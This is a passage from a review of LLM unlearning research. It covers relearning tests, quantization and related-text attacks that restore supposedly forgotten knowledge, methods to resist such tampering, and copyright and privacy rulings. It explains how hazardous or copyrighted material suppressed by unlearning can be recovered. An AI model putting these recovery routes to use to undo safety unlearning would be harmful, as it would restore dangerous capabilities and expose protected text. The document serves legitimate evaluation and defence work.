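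The facts have to be independent, or training on T would teach the model the answers in V. For example, a model couldn't infer when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain from the year the arcade game *Pac-Man* came out, but it could from the year General Franco died, because Juan Carlos succeeded him two days later.

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that the year had been 1949 and that the training data had said so. The weights before unlearning would have been different. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights afterwards should not depend on which year was correct, apart from chance variation in training:

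I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards and Y is the correct answer. If the two years are equally likely, Y holds one bit of information. If someone could recover the right year from the unlearned weights 90% of the time, at least 0.53 bits must remain. High accuracy on V is therefore evidence that the information is still there, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a different kind of training might have recovered it.

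Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. One harmless dataset, Years, lists major 20th-century events and when they happened. Another sorts the MMLU questions into ten broad categories that have little in common. The model unlearned five of these categories, four used as T and one as V, and the other five were the retain set. In each test, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

The third dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with random birth years, so one person's birth year gives no information about another's. No model could have learned these pairings in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first had to teach them by finetuning.

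The researchers used ordinary sentences for unlearning and four-choice questions for the later training and testing, because a model that has lost a fact should fail to recall it in any format. They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on the wrong answers to each question. For the main results, they limited each method's strength so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%.

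### At least 88% for facts from pretraining

RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy on the forget set, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After training on T, accuracy on V returned close to its original level for both Years and MMLU. Deeb and Roger express this as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (starting model's accuracy on V after training on T)

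The rate was at least 88% for every method on facts learned in pretraining. Both models in the formula receive the same extra training, so practice at answering multiple-choice questions should help them about equally.

The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery, because a model can get 25% of the questions right by guessing. For example, if the starting model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 70.4%, regaining 83% of the starting model's margin over guessing. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points, but neither this nor the effect of guessing changes the main finding.

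When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on Years until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, training on T still restored much of the accuracy on V. The need to keep the model useful therefore doesn't explain why the dates could still be recovered. They and earlier evaluators also found that unlearning hazardous knowledge gave only weak protection against attempts to recover it.

### Birthdays that no model could have known

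With Random Birthdays, unlike with real history, Deeb and Roger could start from a model that had never learned the facts. They trained it on T, and its accuracy on V peaked at 31.2%, not far above guessing. Part of that difference may come from choosing the best of several runs. Training on T therefore teaches a model almost nothing about V.

On this dataset, the recovery rate for RMU was again high, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the starting model answers nearly every question correctly, a model that had never learned the birthdays would reach a rate of about 35%. These two methods may have removed most of the birthdays, or hidden them in a way that the test missed.

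Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. If so, TOFU and MUSE may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on pretraining data, because both benchmarks teach the material by finetuning. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and removing duplicates from it changed the result. An earlier version accidentally included some names twice with different birth years, and with that version, training on T did bring the birthdays back. Deeb and Roger noticed the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them.

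They also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and used gradient difference on the second half. The weights trained on the birthdays did not change, yet accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%. Accuracy on other people's birthdays was 82%. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%.

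The test can therefore uncover knowledge even when a model withholds it for only some people. Deeb and Roger warn that it might fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Someone trying to recover forgotten material may not have a sample of the forget set that resembles what they want. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether further training on related text could recover the material even if that text didn't contain the answers, which they call benign relearning. They had noticed that the excerpts used for further training in Lynch and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment contained the answers to some test questions, so they removed such overlaps from their own experiments.

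In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They chose one book by each author, then trained the unlearned model on some of the question-answer pairs that did not mention it. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked to complete a list of his books, the unlearned model wrongly added "Tensor Law" after the first title. After training on pairs that mentioned only the first book, it correctly added "Le Petit Sultan".

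In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues finetuned a copy of Llama 2 on Harry Potter text and then applied Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then trained it further on text that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger".

In both experiments, the missing title or name came back in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after stronger unlearning. Longer relearning did not always raise the success rate, which fell after 40 steps on TOFU.

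These results show that a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain it. Gradient ascent may still be able to remove an answer, since recovery became harder as unlearning went further. The Harry Potter result also doesn't show which stage of training the name came from, because Llama 2 had already learned about Hermione before the extra finetuning.

Hu and colleagues also recovered exact wording after making a model memorise text from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearn it. Training the model on general descriptions of the main characters, written by GPT-4 without quoting the novels, led it to reproduce memorised text again. These descriptions might help a model guess a plot point, but they can't supply the novel's exact words.

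*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributed benign relearning to similar sentence structure and found that a shared topic, which researchers had mostly considered the cause, plays only a limited role. If that is right, harmless text on an unrelated subject could still undo unlearning when its sentences are structured like those in the forget set. Researchers who want a neutral text for comparison would then have to check its sentence structure as well as its subject.

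### Rounding the weights

Forgotten text can also come back without any further training. Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each takes up fewer bits, which lets the model run on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied it to models that had gone through unlearning. Their basic method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

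Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200. Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter. With 4 bits, the step is 200/8, or 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. With 8 bits, the step is 200/128, or about 1.56, so only weights between about −0.78 and 0.78 become zero.

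Suppose unlearning changes one of these weights from 40 to 43. Both values round to 50 with 4 bits, so the change disappears, but with 8 bits they round to 40.6 and 43.8, so it survives. A change this small can also survive 4-bit rounding if it crosses a rounding boundary. For example, a move from 36 to 39 crosses the boundary at 37.5, so the rounded weight jumps from 25 to 50. But if weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 3 crosses one only 12% of the time.

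Unlearning usually changes weights very little, because developers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. The highest rate in the MUSE experiments was 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 when Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B. After 4-bit rounding, an unlearned model can therefore have nearly the same weights as the rounded starting model.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for verbatim memory and utility on the Harry Potter half of MUSE.

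| Model or method | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 8 bits | Verbatim, 4 bits | Utility, full precision | Utility, 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
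| NPO + retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

With a KL penalty, both methods produced models with verbatim scores close to the retrained model's, but rounding the weights to 4 bits brought much of the text back. Rounding also restored the models' knowledge of the wiki, and their utility ended up almost equal to the rounded starting model's. Across all the methods with a retain loss or KL penalty, the average share of the targeted knowledge that models kept rose from 21% at full precision to 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits had no such effect.

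This is strong evidence that the text was still in the weights. Simple rounding can't teach a model the novels, and the retrained model reproduced no more of them after rounding than before. The result also qualifies Deeb and Roger's finding about birthdays, since these models had learned the novels by finetuning and still kept them. Passing the rounding test would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone, because a method could change the weights enough to survive rounding and still only hide it. Gradient ascent without any protection for the retain set scored zero on verbatim memory at every precision, but its utility was also zero.

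### Can the test itself supply the answers?

A model might also do well on V because it is good at working out such answers, even if it has not stored them. A model that never knew the facts can serve as a control. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used Phi-1.5, which Microsoft released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy improved significantly on held-back questions about other people, whom it could not have read about.

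The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improves in the same way after training on some TOFU authors, that alone does not show that it retained information about the others. A researcher would have to subtract the improvement of a model never trained on those other authors.

This objection matters less for some of the earlier experiments than for others. A pattern shared by TOFU questions might help a model choose among four options, but it is unlikely to produce the exact title "Le Petit Sultan". Random Birthdays includes the control that Feng and colleagues ask for, so RMU's high recovery rate on that dataset can hardly come from guessing. However, gradient difference and training on wrong answers passed the test on the same dataset.

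The 88% figure has no such control, because nobody has pretrained a version of Llama 3 without the facts in Years and MMLU. Llama 3's weights may still contain the year Franco died, for example, and the model could infer from it when Juan Carlos became king even if unlearning had removed that date. Some MMLU questions also require understanding, not just memory. For example, someone who understands circuits might work out whether a coil in an instrument for measuring electrical power should have high or low resistance. Comparing the unlearned model with the starting model doesn't solve this problem, since both have the same general ability. So 88% is good evidence that most of the ability to answer remained, but some of those answers may come from reasoning rather than the targeted facts.

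The result can also depend on how researchers score the answers. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, or the average log probability of the tokens in each written option. Feng and colleagues found that further training seemed to restore accuracy on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge when they scored the letters, but accuracy did not recover in the same way when they scored the written options, especially after NPO. A model might therefore pick out the right answer without being much more likely to write it. Deeb and Roger tested recovery only with multiple-choice questions, so their results have this limitation too.

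Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much information a test gives the model and check whether knowledge returns in several formats. They also suggest looking for memorised text, because reproducing a long passage is strong evidence that a model still contains it, though failing to reproduce it proves little. Three of them had earlier measured the ratio of a passage's length to the length of the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce it. For the Harry Potter text that Eldan and Russinovich had tried to remove, this ratio was the same before and after unlearning.

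Their experiments cover only a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks. They show that a relearning test can give a false alarm, but not that unlearning removed the knowledge in the cases where others reported recovery.

### Relearning after newer methods

In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested how quickly models relearned TOFU after unlearning with DareU, their reinforcement-learning method. They trained each unlearned model on the forget set and measured how much the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose. Overlap rose more slowly after DareU than after gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know" answers. But the DareU model was less resistant to relearning than the retrained model.

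Because this training includes the answers, even a model not previously trained on them will improve. The retrained model provides a baseline for the speed of that improvement. DareU improved faster, which suggests that some of the old knowledge remained.

The comparison with the other methods is less clear, because Lu and colleagues measured each model's gain from its own starting point. In their main TOFU results for Llama 2, the three older methods left less overlap on the forget set than DareU, so they had more room to gain. A model that writes gibberish or refuses every question can also gain overlap just by writing normal sentences again, whether or not its weights still hold the facts.

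*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to newer methods. In cybersecurity, models unlearned with several of these methods regained most of the accuracy they had lost, while those unlearned with the most resistant combination regained only a small part. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to where unlearning changes a model's activations, since further training reverses changes along the main directions of variation much more easily than along the minor ones.

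## Can unlearning be made to withstand further training?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why unlearned knowledge comes back so easily, and most suggest a remedy. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning. A model may only stop giving the answers, its internal representation of the facts may weaken, or it may become equivalent to a model retrained without those facts. They find that gradient ascent leaves the underlying representations largely intact, so making a model resist further training requires a deeper change than can be seen in its answers.

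### Simulating the tampering in advance

Ordinary unlearning pays no attention to what happens to the weights afterwards. Its loss gives the same score to a model that has lost a fact and to one that would recall it after a few more training steps. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to fix this with tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), which simulate later finetuning while unlearning is still under way:

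min over θ of E_A[L_F(A(θ))] + λL_R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and A(θ) is what they become after a simulated round of finetuning on the unwanted material. L_F is a loss that is low when the model has forgotten that material, and L_R is the loss on the retain set. The program adjusts the original weights so that the simulated finetuning recovers less of that material.

Each update requires extra training runs, and the training covers only the kinds of finetuning that the developer simulates. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left TAR out of their comparisons because it required a lot of computation and was delicate. They cite two later evaluations in which TAR resisted finetuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

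In the same year, Sheshadri and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to the problem. This method perturbs the activations instead of the weights. At each step, it searches for a change to the activations that makes the model produce the unwanted output, then trains the model to behave properly despite that change. It improved resistance to finetuning only modestly. O'Brien and colleagues added it to circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its activations on unwanted text point in directions unrelated to their original ones. The combination resisted some prompt-based attacks better than circuit breaking alone, but overall the two performed about equally. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier tests that several hundred finetuning steps or fewer could consistently undo such safeguards.

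### Training against the worst small change

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) replace the simulated finetuning with one calculated change to the weights. They plotted the forget-set loss for weights close to those of a model unlearned with NPO, and found that the loss dropped sharply in every direction. A small change to the weights could therefore make the forgotten text likely again.

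Their remedy uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers had designed to help models perform well on new data. It looks for weights that have a low loss and whose neighbours also have a low loss. Applied to unlearning, the objective is

min over θ of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_F(θ + δ)] + λL_R(θ)

The vector δ is a change to the weights, and ρ limits its length. The inner part finds the change that does most to undo the forgetting, and the outer part trains the model to preserve the forgetting despite that change.

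Finding the worst δ exactly would be slow, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope over such a short distance. The worst change then points directly up the slope:

δ = ρ∇L_F(θ) / ‖∇L_F(θ)‖

If there were only two weights and the gradient were (3, 4), its length would be 5. With ρ = 0.01, δ would be (0.006, 0.008), and the forget loss would rise by about 0.05. The program then computes the gradient at this worse point but applies it to the original weights:

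θ_new = θ − η[∇L_F(θ + δ) + λ∇L_R(θ)]

To a first approximation, this is the same as adding ρ‖∇L_F(θ)‖ to the forget loss, which penalises steep slopes. Each update needs three gradients instead of two, two on the forget set and one on the retain set, so compute should rise by roughly half.

Fan and colleagues tested SAM on the Harry Potter half of MUSE. The table gives scores before and after they trained the unlearned models again on part of the forget set.

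| Method | Utility | Verbatim, unlearned | Verbatim, after further training | Knowledge, unlearned | Knowledge, after further training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 67.0 | 99.6 | – | 58.3 | – |
| NPO | 34.7 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| NPO + SAM, ρ = 0.001 | 37.4 | 0.0 | 70.9 | 0.0 | 42.5 |
| NPO + SAM, ρ = 0.01 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| NPO + SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |

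With the best setting, SAM reduced the recovered text by 9 points and the recovered knowledge by 7, without reducing utility. But more than half of the verbatim score still came back. In Fan and colleagues' figures, the model forgot completely at every setting, and the largest ρ mainly damaged its knowledge of the wiki. This contradicts their statement that a ρ of 0.1 prevents effective forgetting.

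The gains were larger on WMDP's biology questions, where NPO lowered accuracy to 26% with or without SAM. After light further training, accuracy rose to 43% without SAM and 30% with it. After heavier training, the plain NPO model reached 63%, about its accuracy before unlearning, while the SAM model reached between 41% and 55%. SAM also helped against automated jailbreaks. However, both NPO models had already lost much of their general knowledge, scoring 44% and 42% on MMLU, compared with 57% for RMU. SAM did little for RMU, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that RMU changes only three layers, while later training can change all of them.

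Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways to smooth the loss, including averaging it over random changes to the weights and averaging the weights themselves over the course of training. All four made NPO more resistant, though SAM did best overall. These results support the idea that sharpness is part of the problem.

However, the protection may not extend far. If δ had a length of 0.01 and were spread evenly over seven billion weights, each weight would change by only about 0.0000001, and ordinary finetuning soon moves weights much further. Xiao and colleagues retested SAM with 30 passes of further training on Years, Deeb and Roger's dataset of historical events and their dates. Accuracy on the held-back events returned to 62.9% for NPO with SAM and 63.4% without it, and SAM made RMU slightly worse.

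A flatter loss may also make unlearning more selective. Liang and Li studied grokking, in which a model memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new data. They applied the same unlearning methods to copies of image classifiers saved before and after this change, and found that the later copies forgot more selectively. They link this to a flatter loss and to less overlap between the gradients for the forget and retain sets. In one experiment, they had a small network unlearn 15% of the photographs in two of its ten classes. Its accuracy on those photographs fell to 25.1% starting from the early copy and to 3.7% starting from the late one.

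Liang and Li count lower accuracy on the removed photographs as better, but a retrained model would still recognise many of them because it would have learned from the other 85% of each class. A score of 3.7% is therefore probably too low. Selective forgetting is also different from resistance to later training. Grokking took five to six times as much training, and Liang and Li present it as a way to study unlearning, not as a practical recommendation. They obtained some of the same benefits with SAM.

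### Changing the minor directions

Xiao and colleagues (2026) attribute the fragility of unlearning to the directions in which it moves a model's activations. Across the tokens in the forget set, activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations they examined have 4,096 dimensions at each layer, but a few dominant components account for most of the variance. The remaining components, called minor components, each contribute very little.

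Xiao and colleagues compared activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after further training. Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant components of the activations, and further training often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components. They found the same pattern with every unlearning loss they tried, and with both LoRA and full finetuning.

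They suggest that the dominant components carry features many texts have in common, such as topic and sentence structure, so training on some texts restores these features for all of them. The minor components carry details specific to one text, and training on other texts gives little information about those. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that further training reverses along component k is about

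1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time training has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second. The formula treats the model as nearly linear and assumes that the new training text has the same dominant components as the forget set, so it is more a guide to the mechanism than a guarantee.

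Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), hides the dominant components from the forget loss. Before unlearning starts, the program computes the average activation on the forget set and the leading components. It then subtracts the part of each activation h that lies along them:

P(h) = h − Σ_k (h·v_k)v_k

The vectors v_k have length 1, and the first is the direction of the average. If activations had only two components and the dominant direction were (1, 0), P would map the activation (10, 1) to (0, 1). RMU's loss then uses P(h) in place of h, which pushes the minor components to change.

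Xiao and colleagues also applied MCU to MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each feed-forward block away from its original direction. They combined both with CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, which removes dominant components from the activations and gradients that determine each weight update. The table gives results on Years, and its last column is accuracy on held-back events after training on the others.

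| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 65.1 | 68.4 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 52.0 | 30.8 | 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 57.1 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 57.2 | 31.7 | 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 60.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 61.5 | 29.0 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.6 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 63.8 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

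After further training, a model unlearned with RMU regained 88% of the accuracy it had lost, but only about 5% when CIR and MCU were both added to RMU. Most of that improvement came from CIR. Adding only MCU still let further training recover more than half of the lost accuracy, and it lowered RMU's MMLU score by almost five points.

On hazardous knowledge, adding MCU to CIR again reduced recovery, even when Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well before the further training. In cybersecurity, reaching that level of forgetting took 208 steps with MCU and 96 without it. Hiding the same number of less dominant or random directions did not give the same resistance, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. There were also gains on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, though some were small.

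The evidence that MCU beats SAM is weaker. In cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR ended at 28.5% after further training when combined with SAM and at 31.6% when combined with MCU. The hazardous-knowledge tests are also small, holding back only a fifth of the 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions, or about 40 and 30. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and rounding the weights for later work, so MCU's resistance to these is unknown.

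### Copying the answers into a different network

SAM and MCU both adjust weights that once held the unwanted knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests whether this is the underlying problem, using a small model that was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean and then had to unlearn Korean. A second model of the same design, trained only on the English text, served as the retrained model.

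The researchers finetuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a network with random starting weights to make the same predictions, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They got the same result when the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

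So even training a model to match a retrained one's answers almost perfectly can leave the knowledge in its weights.

The experiment also suggests a remedy in distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. If the teacher has gone through unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student can learn only what the teacher's predictions reveal, so it does not pick up knowledge that the teacher still has but never shows.

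Distillation can even safely include the unwanted text. MaxEnt, one of the unlearning methods in the experiment, trains a model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. It raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the loss from random guessing over the whole vocabulary, but raised the teacher's loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. The student was trained on equal amounts of Korean and English during distillation, but the teacher's predictions gave it almost no information about which Korean word should come next.

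Students trained this way relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. But a student also copies the damage unlearning did to its teacher. On arithmetic, MaxEnt reduced the teacher's accuracy in addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 80%, while RMU reduced it to 62% and removed less of the teacher's ability to multiply and divide. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's.

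A student that starts from random weights needs as many training steps as the original model did. To reduce this cost, the researchers developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes 0.20 + 0.018, or 0.218. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, and changing β had much less effect than changing α.

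They measured robustness on a scale where 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as good as a retrained model:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_retrained − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the forgotten material after further training. Suppose multiplication accuracy after this training is 80% in the unlearned model, 35% with UNDO and 20% in the retrained model. The robustness is then (80 − 35)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. In the experiments, robustness rose with α, and so did the computation needed to repair the model. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a retrained model's robustness with 60–80% of the computation. SAM was effective at first, but much of what it had removed came back after 500 steps of further training, while UNDO was more robust.

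This takes far more compute than the other remedies. If the ratio held for Llama-2-7B, the repair would take between 111,000 and 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with the one or two that Eldan and Russinovich needed for Harry Potter. The larger saving over retraining is in labelling, because a developer only has to identify enough unwanted text to unlearn from, rather than every document on the subject. In these experiments, the text needed was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

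The results were weaker on a realistic task. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, UNDO made MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to further training, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other robust methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers think they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The task may also be inherently harder, since hazardous and ordinary biology are much more difficult to separate than Korean and English.

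### Leaving the material out of pretraining

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* treats precise filtering of pretraining data as impractical at the necessary scale. Two months later, O'Brien and colleagues showed that imprecise filtering can work even when it takes little compute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents related to the biology in WMDP and some without.

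Their filter has two stages. First, a simple program checks each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from WMDP's biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled documents, then judges the rest. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

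The strongest version skips the classifier and discards every document that the word list flags, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. This removes a good deal of harmless text. In the last phase of training, which used more specialised data, the classifier would have kept almost half of the 9.4% of documents that the list flagged. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

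The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of finetuning on related biology text. This was more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking could withstand, with or without latent adversarial training. The result fits the Korean experiment, since further training has to teach the knowledge from the beginning if the weights never held it.

However, these models were not especially capable. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, whereas Zephyr-7B scored about 64% before unlearning. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from the biology left in its training data, and an experiment at this scale cannot rule that out. Filtering also cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained.

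The released models are still useful for research on unlearning, because a filtered model comes close to the retrained model that WMDP has lacked. Researchers can now apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, train the unlearned and filtered models further on the same text, and see whether the unlearned model regains the hazardous knowledge faster than the filtered one learns it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that, even without further training, a model trained on filtered data could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts how the model processes such text, whatever its source, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood further training combined with hazardous information in the prompt.

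## Is unlearning good enough for copyright, privacy or safety?

An unlearning method that leaves knowledge in the weights may still be good enough for some purposes. Shankar and colleagues propose separate minimum standards for copyright, privacy and safety. For copyrighted text, they think the model usually only has to stop reproducing it. For personal data, the model's internal representation of the facts must weaken too, because an attacker may use membership inference or further training. For hazardous knowledge, they accept only a model equivalent to one retrained without it, and no method in their survey reliably produces such a model.

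These standards are based on what an attacker could do. Courts and regulators ask different questions, and a German ruling suggests that stopping a model from outputting protected text may not be enough for copyright.

### Copyright: is suppressed text still a copy?

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can contain copies of works in its training data.

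In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court upheld most of GEMA's claims, including those for an injunction and damages.

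Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated memorising the lyrics as an act of copying, separate from the copying that occurred when the chatbot gave them to a user. German law permits some copying for text and data mining. The court accepted that this covered preparing the training data but not training the model.

PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges inferred the memorisation by comparing the chatbot's answers with the lyrics in the training data. They ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They still considered this copying, although the model held the lyrics only as probabilities, because EU law covers copying in any form.

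In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, so it dropped that part of its claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported or distributed an "infringing copy" in the form of the model. The judge decided that it had not. In a passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, she wrote that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are the product of patterns learned in training.

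The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, notes that the English court decided on the evidence before it that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained copies of Getty's photographs. The Munich court had answers that matched the lyrics. An English judge might rule differently if a claimant had extracted a whole novel from a language model.

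*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports extracting large amounts of some popular books, including Rowling's. Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers' initial worst-case estimate, and the researchers could reconstruct one of these books from a single passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering four whole books nearly verbatim, including the first Harry Potter novel, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model.

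Neither court considered a model that had gone through unlearning. On the Munich court's reasoning, the infringement lies partly in the model, so suppressed text could still count as a copy if someone can recover it. However, GEMA proved its case with ordinary answers, which a suppressed model would no longer give. A rights holder would need other evidence, such as a demonstration that rounding the weights brings the text back, which would require access to the weights. The court also did not need to decide how much effort a claimant may put into recovering a text before the text no longer counts as part of the model.

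Blocking prompts is much simpler than unlearning, and it had a large effect in the English case. Getty dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

Higher courts may still change both results. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal in the Getty case as pending. OpenAI is appealing too, and Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports the company's objection that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that users can simply retrieve. In July 2026, the same Munich chamber rejected a similar defence from Suno, whose model generates music, in a ruling that isn't final either. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* explains that the court again found copying within the model, of six well-known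 pieces of music.

American copyright law protects more than exact wording. Courts ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and Bogen and colleagues point out that no program can settle this for every work. The law may also allow a parody that uses protected material. A model that has unlearned everything resembling Spiderman might be unable to draw a lawful parody of him, or even another superhero in similar colours. A filter that blocks Spiderman must recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him.

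Bogen and colleagues question whether a retrained model is useful evidence in such a case. Suppose a company retrains its model without a novelist's book and the new model still writes similar passages. They reject the company's argument that the book did not cause the similarity, because other copies of the book, or works derived from it, may remain in the data. If the passages disappear after retraining, they also doubt that the novelist can claim this as proof that the book caused them, since two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt quite differently.

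### Privacy: what does erasure require?

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data. The right has exceptions, such as for some research and for data that an organisation must keep in the public interest. Experts still disagree about how the right applies to a trained model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, addressed part of this question at the request of Ireland's regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is guidance for national regulators, so courts may still disagree.

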